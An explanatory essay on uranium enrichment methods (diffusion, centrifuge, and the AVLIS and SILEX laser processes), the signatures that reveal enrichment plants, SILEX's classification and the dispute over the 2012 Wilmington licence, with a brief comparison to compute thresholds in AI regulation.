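# Laser uranium enrichment and its detectability, compared with the falling compute needs of AI training

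## What uranium enrichment is and what gives a plant away

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium above its natural level of 0.7 percent. Uranium-235 and the far more common uranium-238 are isotopes, atoms of the same element that have different weights, but only uranium-235 splits easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while a uranium bomb takes about 90 percent. Only two enrichment methods, gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, have worked on a commercial scale, and a third, which uses lasers, is now close to it. According to *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, laser plants should be smaller than centrifuge plants and use less electricity, which may make them easier to hide.

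AI regulators face a related problem. Many rules and proposals cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), and very large training runs are hard to conceal. But better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability, so these rules could weaken, much as controls on enrichment would weaken if plants became too small to notice.

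### Fuel and bomb material from one process

The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants rely on their slight difference in weight. A uranium-238 atom has three more neutrons than a uranium-235 atom and is about 1.3 percent heavier. The plants work with uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a uranium compound that turns easily to gas. UF6 also suits enrichment because fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its public guide, *Uranium Enrichment*. The gas that enters a plant is called the feed. It leaves in two streams: the product, which has a higher proportion of uranium-235 than the feed, and the tails, which have a lower one.

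The line between fuel and weapons material is a convention and marks no physical change. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) has less than 20 percent uranium-235 and highly enriched uranium (HEU) has 20 percent or more, but a plant that makes LEU can go on to make HEU. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, "precisely the same machines" do both jobs.

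Most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium reaches fuel grade. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the industry's trade body, gives the yield from one tonne of natural uranium as 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel or, "conceivably", 5.6 kg of weapon-grade material. At fuel grade, the plant has already discarded nearly nine-tenths of the original tonne as tails, so every further step handles only what remains. A plant large enough to fuel a single commercial reactor could therefore produce highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008).

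This is why governments treat enrichment as a chokepoint, meaning a step that a dangerous project cannot avoid and that others can see or control. Wood and his co-authors call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. It requires either enriching uranium or making plutonium in a reactor and separating it from the spent fuel. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wanted multilateral control of both methods. The IAEA's *Expert Group Meeting on Control of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* records that in 2003 he suggested their wide spread could be the "Achilles heel" of the effort to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. The IAEA itself uses safeguards, which are measures to check that nuclear material does not go from civilian use into weapons.

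### Measuring the work

Enrichers sell their service, and analysts compare plants, in separative work units (SWU). An SWU measures how much sorting a plant has done, and it depends only on the masses of feed, product and tails and the share of uranium-235 in each. Popular definitions are often unclear about this. The NRC describes the SWU as a level of "effort or energy", whereas Wood and colleagues state that separative work "is not a measure of energy". Two plants can do the same number of SWU and use very different amounts of electricity.

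The formula rests on a value function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either direction, so it gives a number to how well sorted a kilogram is. For a mass F of feed, P of product and W of tails, the separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

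SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Take one kilogram of reactor fuel at 4.5 percent, made from natural uranium (0.711 percent by weight) in a plant that leaves 0.3 percent in its tails. All the uranium-235 in the feed must end up in either the product or the tails, and that fixes the amount of feed:

F = (4.5 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 10.2 kg

The tails are then 9.2 kg. V comes to 2.78 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so the work is

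2.78 + 9.2 × 5.77 − 10.2 × 4.87 ≈ 6.2 SWU

In this sum, a kilogram of the enriched uranium has a lower value than a kilogram of natural uranium, because 4.5 percent is nearer to an even mixture than 0.711 percent is. The gain in value comes entirely from the tails, more than nine kilograms of uranium from which the plant has removed over half the uranium-235.

An enricher chooses the tails level, and a lower level uses less uranium but more separative work. According to the World Nuclear Association, making a kilogram of fuel enriched to 5 percent takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of feed with tails at 0.25 percent, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kg with tails at 0.20 percent. An enricher with cheap separative work can therefore make the same fuel from less uranium. A typical large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year.

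### Diffusion and the centrifuge

Gaseous diffusion pushes UF6 through a porous barrier. Lighter molecules move a little faster and get through more often, so the gas on the far side contains slightly more uranium-235. One pass enriches the gas very little, so a plant making reactor fuel repeats the step well over a thousand times. Before each repetition, it has to compress the gas again and remove the heat this produces. The compression and cooling use about 2,400 kWh of electricity per SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association. Enriching the kilogram of fuel in the example above this way would have taken about 15,000 kWh. The association also repeats an estimate that enrichment plants accounted for 7 percent of all US electricity demand at the height of the Cold War.

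The gas centrifuge spins UF6 in a tall cylinder at very high speed. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. A single machine handles little gas but separates it far better than a diffusion barrier does, so a plant needs far fewer repetitions and no large bank of compressors. Modern centrifuge plants use 40 to 50 kWh per SWU, roughly a fiftieth of the diffusion figure, which cuts the energy for the example kilogram to about 300 kWh. Centrifuges replaced diffusion because they were cheaper to run. They did 72 percent of the world's enrichment in 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the last commercial diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, shut in 2013. Every commercial enrichment plant operating today uses centrifuges.

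### A plant nobody could overlook

The first large diffusion plant was K-25, which the US Army's wartime atomic bomb project built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1943. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes 54 connected four-storey buildings in a U shape, almost half a mile long, with nearly two million square feet of floor. Builders moved about three million cubic yards of earth to level the ground. They started with the power station, the largest steam-electric plant built until then. The project employed 12,000 workers and cost $500 million, up from the estimated $100 million that President Roosevelt had approved. It placed thousands of equipment orders with firms such as Chrysler, some of which had to build new factories to fill them. The town of Oak Ridge, planned for 13,000 people, had 50,000 by the summer of 1944, according to the Department of Energy's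 *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*.

The Army kept the purpose of the Oak Ridge plant secret, even from many of the people who worked there. This secrecy was enough in 1944, when no foreign government had a satellite to photograph the site. A few decades later, any state with good satellite imagery could have found such a plant and made a fair guess at its function from its size and power lines.

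### The kinds of signature

A signature is anything observable from outside that reveals an activity. K-25 had nearly all of the ones that matter for enrichment.

Floor area is the easiest sign to see from above. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) used commercial satellite images to follow North Korea's construction of centrifuge halls. The search also included the support buildings that a production-scale plant needs, usually on the same site, for assembling and maintaining the machines and handling UF6. Yongbyon was already a known nuclear centre, though, so people were watching it. NTI puts commercial centrifuge plants at tens of thousands of square metres; a plant sized for a few weapons would be far smaller.

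The clearest signs of a diffusion plant were its electricity use and the heat this produced. Paducah drew between 900 and 1,750 megawatts in 2011 and 2012 while producing over 10 million SWU, according to the NRC's draft *Report to Congress on the Health, Safety, and Environmental Conditions*. This fits the rule of 2,400 kWh per SWU, which gives an average of about 1,370 megawatts for 10 million SWU over two years. When the plant closed, the Times Free Press' *TVA suffers blow, loses biggest customer* reported the closure as a loss for the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power utility. Centrifuges could have done the same work on less than 30 megawatts. Wood and colleagues give 10,000 watts per square metre for a diffusion plant and about 160 for a centrifuge plant, which is comparable to a food-service business and too little for infrared cameras to pick out. Zhang and von Hippel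 (2000) studied satellite images as a way to check that diffusion plants had stopped running, but centrifuge plants give off too little heat for that check to work well.

Emissions are traces of uranium that escape and settle nearby, where inspectors can sample soil, water or dust and measure the uranium's isotopes. This is a powerful test at a known site, since no natural process produces enriched uranium in such a form. The test is weak at a distance because most of the gas in a centrifuge plant is below atmospheric pressure, so leaks draw air in and let little UF6 out. Wood and colleagues judge detection impossible beyond a few kilometres. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) still list wide-area environmental monitoring, along with satellite imagery, among the remote methods that experts often consider most promising.

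Purchases leave evidence when a project needs unusual materials or machines that few firms supply, and export controls require suppliers to apply for a licence. This evidence becomes scarcer as industry spreads. The Federation of American Scientists argues that high-strength materials and precision machine tools are now common enough that a growing number of countries can make centrifuge parts themselves.

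People can give a plant away by talking, defecting or being noticed, and they can find evidence that no sensor would. Non-government sources revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building there. Iran later told the IAEA that its centrifuge programme had by then been under way in secret for more than 15 years.

The main signature that safeguards rely on is a discrepancy in a state's declared uranium. The uranium in the feed must equal the uranium in the product and tails, as in the worked example, so a shortfall in the state's accounts suggests that some has gone elsewhere. But the accounts cover only the uranium that inspectors know about, so a state with an undeclared source of ore can feed a hidden plant without causing a shortfall.

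### What the centrifuge did to the chokepoint

For several decades, the scale of diffusion plants and the difficulty of the technology did much to limit the spread of enrichment. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2006), ElBaradei said the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had assumed that few countries could master nuclear technology and that export controls would deal with those few. He now feared there would be about 20 "virtual" weapons states, countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants that could build a bomb at short notice. By then, the black market run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands, had sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya.

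*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. It concludes that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help, and that finding a clandestine programme is enormously difficult. If so, institutions that guard the technology will fail, and governments should address why states want weapons. The record is more mixed. Iraq's centrifuge project floundered until disaffected German engineers helped it, Libya gave up its equipment, and Natanz became public before it had enriched uranium in quantity. Still, Iran's programme stayed hidden for fifteen years. These cases also offer little reassurance because they include only programmes that were found.

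To conclude that a country has no undeclared plants, the IAEA has to prove a negative, as Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016) point out in *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*. They write that the "weak physical signatures" of centrifuge plants limit what remote sensing can contribute, though they expect some help from better commercial imagery and new ways of analysing environmental samples. Any claim that lasers would make enrichment harder to detect has to compare them with centrifuges, because the huge, power-hungry gaseous diffusion plants that outsiders could hardly miss had already gone from commercial enrichment by 2013, before any laser plant had opened.

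## The SILEX process and the laser methods before it

Diffusion plants and centrifuges sort uranium isotopes by weight, while laser methods sort them by the light they absorb. Atoms and molecules absorb light only at particular wavelengths, and the three extra neutrons in uranium-238 shift its wavelengths very slightly from those of uranium-235. A laser with a pure enough colour can therefore excite (add energy to) one isotope and leave the other alone. The physicist Mark Raizen calls the difference in wavelength the "isotope shift" in *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation* (2013), a printed debate with Francis Slakey of the American Physical Society.

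After the laser excites the uranium-235, the plant still has to separate it from the mixture. Researchers have tried three main ways of doing this.

All three promise far fewer steps than older methods. A machine that sorts by weight can only do as well as the tiny difference in weight allows, but Power Magazine's *SILEX Process Promises Third-Generation Uranium Enrichment Technology for U.S* (2013) notes that laser separation has no such ceiling and could in theory finish the job in one pass. Engineers measure a single pass by its separation factor:

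α = [x_P / (1 − x_P)] / [x_F / (1 − x_F)]

Here x_F is the share of uranium-235 in the feed and x_P is the share in the product, so α is the factor by which one pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Enriching natural uranium to 4.5 percent for fuel multiplies that ratio by about 6.6. This would take three passes with a separation factor of 2 (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), or one pass with a factor of 20. According to the World Nuclear Association, a centrifuge plant may need 10 to 20 stages.

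GLE claims a factor of between 2 and 20 for SILEX. Even if the claim is right, the factor does not determine the size of a plant, because it does not measure how much uranium a machine can treat in an hour. A plant with only three stages could still need many machines running in parallel in each.

### Atomic vapour: taking an electron from the metal

The first laser method, atomic vapour laser isotope separation (AVLIS), works on single uranium atoms. The plant heats uranium metal in a vacuum chamber until it vaporises, then shines laser light through the vapour. The light knocks an electron off each uranium-235 atom it excites, leaving the atom positively charged. Negatively charged plates attract these atoms, and the enriched metal condenses there and runs off to solidify. The uranium-238 atoms stay uncharged, so they drift past the plates and settle on a separate collector as tails.

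Not all laser enrichment uses UF6. SILEX does, but AVLIS uses uranium metal vapour, so inspectors who want to catch undeclared laser work have to pay attention to uranium metal as well. Many accounts wrongly state that all enrichment uses UF6. The article *SILEX*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that any enrichment technology "must first rely on" the compound. It concludes that laser plants will depend on the same upstream supply that inspectors already monitor, which holds for SILEX but not for AVLIS. The World Nuclear Association makes the same general statement about UF6, then describes AVLIS's use of metal vapour further down the same page.

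Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in California, began experiments on atomic vapor laser isotope separation (AVLIS) in the early 1970s, seeking a cheap source of reactor fuel and of nuclear material for national security. In 1985 the Department of Energy picked AVLIS to replace its ageing diffusion plants. Congress transferred the government's enrichment business to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) in 1992, and USEC, which later became a private company, also took on AVLIS. A pilot plant at Livermore ran for more than a year and a half from late 1997 and processed several thousand kilograms of uranium.

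By December 1997 Livermore's AVLIS separator had met its target of 400 hours of continuous running before it needed refurbishment. Corrosion then cut the next three runs well short, and the team blamed a minor impurity in the uranium. By March 1999 several tests had reached 80 percent of the target for enrichment efficiency, and Livermore's managers believed they were a few months from showing that AVLIS could match or beat the cost of every existing method. The pilot plant had by then confirmed only that AVLIS's costs were comparable to those of US gaseous diffusion, the most expensive method still in use.

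USEC stopped the programme in June 1999, after spending on it had reached about $2 billion. USEC (1999) told investors that the remaining problems would take at least another year to fix and would push the cost of a plant above the earlier estimate of $2.5 billion, while the market price of enrichment was too low for an adequate return. Livermore put more weight on the company's short-term finances, including its wish to keep paying dividends, and insisted that the decision did not reflect on the technology. Raizen attributes the end of the programme mainly to the high cost and complexity of the lasers. USEC had a decision to defend, and Livermore had just lost its funding. Their accounts are both consistent with a process that worked but was not yet cheap enough.

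Livermore's figures for AVLIS also bear on whether a laser plant would be easy to hide. The laboratory expected a commercial plant to need 84 separator units instead of more than 150,000 centrifuges, which would have made it much smaller. But it also expected the plant to use 5 percent as much electricity as a diffusion plant, or about 120 kWh per SWU, given the usual 2,400 kWh for diffusion. That is more than twice what a modern centrifuge plant uses.

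France ran its own version, called SILVA, and closed it after a four-year programme that ended in 2003 and produced about 200 kg of uranium enriched to 2.5 percent.

### Molecular separation: breaking up UF6

The second method, molecular laser isotope separation (MLIS), starts from UF6 and so fits more easily into the existing fuel industry. The uranium and fluorine atoms in UF6 vibrate against each other at rates that depend on their weights, so a molecule with uranium-235 vibrates at a slightly different rate from one with uranium-238. One laser sets only the uranium-235 molecules vibrating, and a second laser then breaks a fluorine atom off those molecules. This leaves uranium pentafluoride (UF5), a solid that drops out of the gas as a powder, which a filter can catch.

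The main difficulty is that the plant has to turn the UF5 powder back into UF6 after every stage before the uranium can go through another pass. This chemical processing removes much of the benefit of needing few stages. Power Magazine also describes MLIS as less efficient than AVLIS and up to four times as energy-intensive, which would put its energy use well above that of a modern centrifuge plant.

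Los Alamos National Laboratory explored the molecular route in the 1970s, but the Department of Energy later dropped it in favour of AVLIS. Most other research on laser enrichment had also wound down by the 1990s, because laser methods still needed long and uncertain development, while centrifuges already worked well and were getting cheaper.

### Condensation repression: keeping excited molecules apart

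A third method, called condensation repression, also uses UF6 feed and a selective laser but does not break the molecule. As UF6 gas cools, its molecules tend to stick to others and form clusters, which is the first step towards condensing. A molecule that has just absorbed laser light has extra energy and is less likely to stick. If the laser excites only the uranium-235 molecules, more of them stay single while the uranium-238 molecules gather into clusters. The single molecules are much lighter than the clusters and move away from them, so the plant can draw off one stream richer in uranium-235 and another poorer in it.

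The method avoids the main drawback of MLIS because the uranium stays as UF6 throughout and can go straight from one pass to the next without chemical processing. The laser also does less, since it only needs to make a molecule vibrate. However, the effect requires a delicate balance in which the gas is cold enough for clusters to form but does not condense all at once.

Outside physicists think SILEX works this way, but its owners have not confirmed it. In *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, Silex Systems, the Australian company that invented the process, mentions only "highly selective laser excitation" of UF6 molecules that contain uranium-235 and does not explain how the plant collects them. The fullest public argument for condensation repression is physicist Ryan Snyder's study in *Science & Global Security*, which Laser Focus World covered in *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology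 may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016). Snyder's estimate of a small weapons-scale plant, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016) summarised, assumes this mechanism.

A similar method called CRISLA uses the same idea as SILEX. The World Nuclear Association reports that a US company, NeuTrek, hoped to take it to a pilot plant. In one version, the unexcited molecules condense on a cold surface, leaving gas that is richer in uranium-235. The physical principle is therefore public, and the secrecy about SILEX covers the engineering and performance of one version of it.

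### From Sydney to North Carolina

Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve invented SILEX at Lucas Heights, a suburb of Sydney. The US government dates the company's work on it from 1992. In 1996 USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process. When USEC announced in June 1999 that it was giving up on AVLIS, it named SILEX and the gas centrifuge as the technologies it would look at next.

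Cooperation between the United States and Australia then needed a treaty, because a 1979 agreement between them did not allow the exchange of secret or sensitive enrichment technology. The two governments signed a separate *Agreement for Cooperation Between Australia and the United States of America* in Washington on 28 October 1999, and President Clinton sent it to Congress the following week. Silex Systems dates the agreement to May 2000, which is probably when it came into force. It runs for 30 years unless the two governments extend it.

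The agreement bans any use of the technology, or of uranium made with it, for nuclear explosives or any military purpose. Neither side may use the technology to enrich uranium to 20 percent or more unless both agree. Australia may do research and development but may not build an enrichment plant under the agreement without an amendment, which the US government would treat as a new agreement for Congress to review.

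The military ban also binds the United States. Clinton told Congress that uranium from a SILEX plant could not be used in American warheads or naval reactors, or to help make tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in warheads (White House, 1999). The Department of Energy would therefore have to ensure that other enrichment methods stayed available for defence. The ban does not bind a third country that develops a similar process on its own. The agreement even preserves each partner's right to develop similar technologies separately, as long as it does not use the other's data.

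USEC left the project in 2003. In 2006 General Electric took an exclusive licence from Silex Systems (Dalton, 2006, *Silex And GE Sign Agreement On Third Generation Enrichment Technology*). The plan was to build a test loop, then a pilot plant and finally a full commercial plant. In 2007 the technology moved from Sydney to the United States, and General Electric formed GLE with Hitachi, its Japanese nuclear partner. The Canadian uranium producer Cameco joined in 2008, paying $124 million for 24 percent of the company. General Electric kept 51 percent, and only board members with US citizenship and security clearance could see the project's classified information or control its protection.

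GLE received a US licence for a plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, in 2012 but never built it. In 2016 General Electric and Hitachi announced that they wanted to sell their 76 percent share, and in 2019 Silex Systems and Cameco agreed to buy it for $20 million, with payment deferred. That price implied a value of about $26 million for the whole company, compared with about $517 million when Cameco bought its original stake. Weak demand for enrichment after the 2011 Fukushima accident explains part of this fall, and the sellers' wish to leave probably lowered the price too. Still, General Electric knew the classified results when it agreed to sell at that price.

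### Private research as a state secret

US officials can normally classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. But the Atomic Energy Act treats all information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material as Restricted Data, a category of secret, until the government declassifies it, no matter who came up with it. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), a Secrecy News bulletin by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that this could in theory cover a weapon design that a private citizen had scribbled on a napkin.

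The government used that power on SILEX. In its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (19 June 2001), the Department of Energy announced that it had classified parts of the process as privately generated Restricted Data, without identifying which parts. According to Silex Systems, Australia classified the technology at the same time. The owners did not object, and a department official called the classification process "non-adversarial". They had reason to accept it, since a company that wanted to sell enrichment in the United States would need the government's trust and licences anyway, and secrecy also keeps competitors away.

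Aftergood wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* that SILEX was the only private invention the government had classified in this way. The Federation later corrected this after the head of the Department of Energy's classification office recalled at least one more case, involving "an AVLIS-like technology". A former head of the office added some laser-fusion research from the early 1970s. The government had been watching private enrichment research for decades before SILEX. The correction mentions a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the department, told anyone working on isotope separation to report to it once they had demonstrated a process.

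Secrecy may slow the spread of the engineering, but it has a poor record. Slakey and Cohen, a physicist and an economist who wrote in 2010 against commercialising SILEX, note that calutrons (the electromagnetic separators of the Second World War), centrifuges and advanced centrifuges all spread despite efforts to keep them secret. Australia's foreign ministry responded to this kind of concern by saying that SILEX equipment needs industrial skills that only a few countries have. If so, a stolen design would be of little use to most governments, though the countries that could use it are also those most able to develop their own laser process.

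### Claims that outsiders cannot check

More important for judging whether laser plants would be hard to find, the secrecy also means that almost all the public figures come from companies that want to sell the technology. Outsiders know that SILEX uses UF6 and a laser that acts mainly on uranium-235, and they have a plausible account of the rest of the process. They do not know how much uranium a machine treats, how much electricity it uses per SWU or how well it performs over months. In 2013, Power Magazine listed both the separation factor and the capacity of a laser stage as unknown or classified.

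The most widely repeated claim about SILEX concerns its efficiency. In 2006 a Silex executive expected the process to be 1.6 to 16 times as efficient as first-generation gas centrifuges, according to Slakey and Cohen, who called such claims "impossible to verify". The upper end of that range would be a large advance, but the lower end might be no advance at all, because centrifuges have improved a great deal since the first generation. It is also unclear what "efficient" means here. Slakey and Cohen measure enrichment efficiency in SWU per megawatt-hour, but a company selling a plant may care more about total cost.

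People repeated the number without its qualifications. Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* reported that Slakey told a Capitol Hill briefing that SILEX was up to 16 times more efficient than centrifuges, with no mention of the first generation or the lower figure. A company had offered the number to attract investors and political support, and critics then used its most alarming version to argue that the technology was dangerous. Slakey and Cohen also cite the company's statement that a SILEX plant would take up 75 percent less space than a centrifuge plant as evidence that such a plant would be extremely hard to detect. If the company exaggerated, the critics' argument is weaker too.

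The CSIS article is more cautious than the companies, describing each pass through SILEX as producing "only a modest increase in enrichment". That is hard to reconcile with a separation factor near 20, though it could fit one near 2. A very high factor may also waste uranium-235, because a process can usually produce a small stream of highly enriched gas if it leaves most of it behind in the tails. GLE's range of 2 to 20 does not show which factor a commercial plant would operate at.

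The most informed public doubts about SILEX came from John Lyman, a scientist at Los Alamos (not Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists). In February 2005 John Lyman visited Silex Systems with three IAEA representatives, a few months after Greenpeace had warned that SILEX could help nuclear weapons spread by making enrichment simpler. In a paper he wrote after the visit, he concluded that the process was "not currently capable" of producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium. Laser Focus World's *Silex uranium-enrichment scheme may not be mature enough for practical use* (2007) set out his reasons.

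His main objection was to throughput. The lasers fired in short pulses while the gas flowed continuously, so nearly all of it passed through between pulses and was never irradiated. This reduces the amount of uranium the plant enriches, and it also lowers the overall separation factor, because untreated gas dilutes the product. Suppose the laser reaches a tenth of the gas and doubles the share of uranium-235 in the product from that tenth, while the rest comes out unchanged. The share in the whole product is then only 1.1 times that in the feed (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1).

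Lyman named two further limits. The gas has to be cold for the laser to distinguish the isotopes well, but cold UF6 condenses suddenly if it is too dense, so each machine can hold very little. The lasers also turned only a tiny fraction of their electricity into light of the right wavelength. The first limit would tend to make a plant larger and the second would raise its power use, and either would make the plant easier to find.

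Lyman's criticisms of the early equipment may well be out of date. He saw a laboratory in 2005, and GLE announced in 2025 that it had completed a large-scale demonstration. He did not claim that the process could never work, and he expected a mature plant to have much faster lasers. His point about throughput still matters, however, because the companies' separation factor leaves it out, and nobody can calculate the size of a plant with a given output without it. The CSIS article, published after the 2025 demonstration, still describes independent verification of GLE's claims about energy use and flexibility as limited.

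The history of laser research is a reason to be wary of company forecasts. Slakey and Cohen counted more than 20 countries that had tried laser enrichment in the two decades before 2010, "without much success". In 2000 Livermore called its laser method the future of enrichment, a year after its only customer withdrew. All of these programmes ended before anyone built a commercial plant, so outsiders have never been able to check forecasts of a laser plant's power use or floor area against an operating one.

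Inspectors have also had little evidence from the United States. The US government chooses which civilian sites to open to IAEA safeguards, and it left GLE's laser development and testing areas off the list, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* This protects the design, but it also keeps the IAEA from learning first-hand what a working laser plant looks like, which it would need to know to recognise one elsewhere.

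## The 2012 licence for Wilmington and the refusal to assess proliferation risk

GLE applied in June 2009 for a licence to build the first commercial SILEX plant, at Wilmington, North Carolina. The NRC, which licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States, had to decide whether the plant would be safe and whether the company could protect its uranium and its secrets. Critics wanted the agency to consider proliferation too, meaning the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, because they feared that a working laser plant would make it easier for other governments to enrich uranium secretly. The NRC declined to require such an assessment. It granted the licence in September 2012 and rejected a formal petition on the subject in 2013. In doing so it published figures for the size and power use of the Wilmington design, which are better evidence on whether a laser plant would be easy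 to hide than the company's earlier publicity.

### Slakey and Cohen's case against the plant

Slakey and Cohen set out the critics' argument in "Stop Laser Enrichment", published in *Nature* in March 2010. They wrote that enrichment had become exponentially more efficient over 60 years, and that small plants that use little power are far easier to build in secret. They expected the trend to lead to plants so cheap and small that they would be "virtually undetectable by satellites". They asked Congress to discourage the technology and the NRC to examine the proliferation risk before granting a licence.

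In a follow-up article that July, Slakey and Cohen argued that a very small plant that uses little electricity may escape satellites, need no dedicated power source and give off too little heat to detect. They relied on the company's claims that a SILEX plant would need 75 percent less space and substantially less energy than a centrifuge plant. Centrifuge plants were already hard to find, as Iran's recently declared plant at Qom had shown, so they concluded that a SILEX plant would be even harder to find.

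The critics' argument about space is stronger than their argument about power. Infrared cameras already miss centrifuge plants, so a laser plant would gain little cover by using even less power. Robert Rosner, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory who supported the critics, told APS, the American Physical Society, that the two older methods were energy-intensive and "therefore easily detectable", which is true of diffusion but not of centrifuges. The efficiency trend is also a weak guide to lasers. Most of the improvement came from the switch from diffusion to centrifuges, and Livermore forecast that AVLIS, a laser method, would use more power than centrifuges, though less than diffusion.

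Slakey and Cohen then set the risk against what the public would gain. US reactors produced 806 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2007. Their fuel cost 0.45 cents per kilowatt-hour, and enrichment made up about half of that, or $1.8 billion for the year. The two authors assumed that laser plants would halve this bill and that the whole saving would reach the country's 113.6 million households:

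$1.8 billion ÷ 2 ÷ 113.6 million ÷ 12 ≈ $0.66 a month per household

They also tried assumptions more favourable to lasers. If US nuclear output doubled by 2025, the saving would double to $1.32. If the price of enrichment also halved and that of natural uranium doubled, utilities would buy 40 percent more separative work to save uranium, adding 53 cents for a total of $1.85. Slakey used the $1.85 figure at his Capitol Hill briefing in 2012, according to Physics Today. But in its own documents, Silex expected the process to win at most a quarter of the market within 15 years, which cuts the saving to about 45 cents. That figure is for a nuclear industry twice its actual size, whereas the 66 cents is for the existing industry with lasers doing all of its enrichment. For the existing industry and a quarter of the market, the same method gives about 17 cents.

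Replacing old diffusion plants with centrifuges would have achieved some of this saving without lasers. The US price of enrichment still included those plants, which cost $160 per SWU, while Slakey and Cohen put modern centrifuges at $80.

Slakey and Cohen's comparison is weak because it doesn't estimate how much the licence would raise the chance of a secret weapons programme. Anyone who thought the increase negligible had no reason to give up the savings, which were 66 cents a month per household but $900 million a year in total. Most industrial improvements look trivial when their savings are divided among 113.6 million households and twelve months. Slakey and Cohen also counted only electricity bills, while GLE's president, Chris Monetta, was more interested in a steady domestic supply of enriched uranium, as he said in World Nuclear News' *Laser enrichment one step closer as licence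 issued* (2012).

### Whether stopping Wilmington would have stopped lasers

Supporters of the plant told Slakey and Cohen that the best way to control SILEX was to develop it in the United States. The National Interest reported that General Electric had a good record on export controls and a financial reason to protect its process. A US official and GE-Hitachi representatives told Global Security Newswire in July 2010 that if the NRC refused the licence, the rights would go back to Australia and out of Washington's control. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2011), a disarmament group, enclosed that article with its letters to the State Department. The worry about losing control seems overstated, because the 1999 agreement between the United States and Australia did not let Australia build an enrichment plant without an amendment that Congress would review.

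Slakey and Cohen replied that earlier enrichment secrets had leaked, and they wanted the NRC to check whether GLE could secure its design and core discoveries against theft. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Physics Today that security clearances for the people who now knew the process were not enough, because the company would have to prevent leaks for the decades the plant ran.

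Others thought that some country would develop laser enrichment whatever the United States did. Slakey and Cohen answered that enrichment technologies had historically reached rogue states only after someone had proved them at industrial scale, so every year of delay was worthwhile. A supporter of nuclear power, writing in Atomic Insights' *Non-proliferation Community Working To Hamper Innovation*, doubted that anyone without GLE's skills and experience could master so difficult a process, and accused the critics of trying to keep innovations from the nuclear industry. But if only a company like GLE can make laser enrichment work, the decision to license GLE matters a great deal, as the critics argued.

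Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, argued in *From Rags to Enriches* (2011) that refusing the licence would come too late. He wrote that a secret can lose most of its value once rivals know only that something is possible, which he had heard intelligence people call a "fact of" compromise. GE-Hitachi had announced in 2010 that SILEX worked efficiently, and newspapers had reported it. Ford therefore expected other countries and firms to take up laser research whether or not the NRC approved the Wilmington plant.

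Ford also pointed out that inefficiency had never deterred governments seeking a bomb. South Africa enriched the uranium for its weapons with a process that used about 4,000 kWh per SWU, more than gaseous diffusion. Iran had secretly experimented with laser enrichment years before SILEX looked commercially viable.

This last point is right about making bomb material, but Slakey and Cohen were worried about hiding the plant that makes it. Ford took no position on that question, or on the licence itself, because he thought the public could not know whether a SILEX plant would be detectable. His example of Iraq does complicate their argument. Before 1991 nobody looked for calutrons there, because nobody expected a government to use such a wasteful method, so a plant can escape notice without being small or efficient.

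The "fact of" argument depends on how much GE-Hitachi's announcement had proved. A company's report that its tests went well is much weaker evidence than a plant selling fuel at a profit. Days after the NRC granted the licence, Acton said in Scientific American's *U.S. Grants License for Laser-Powered Uranium Enrichment* that the public knew only that the company had built a test loop, a small installation for trying out the process. He called anything beyond that "pure speculation". Other governments had therefore not yet seen the industrial proof that Slakey and Cohen wanted to delay.

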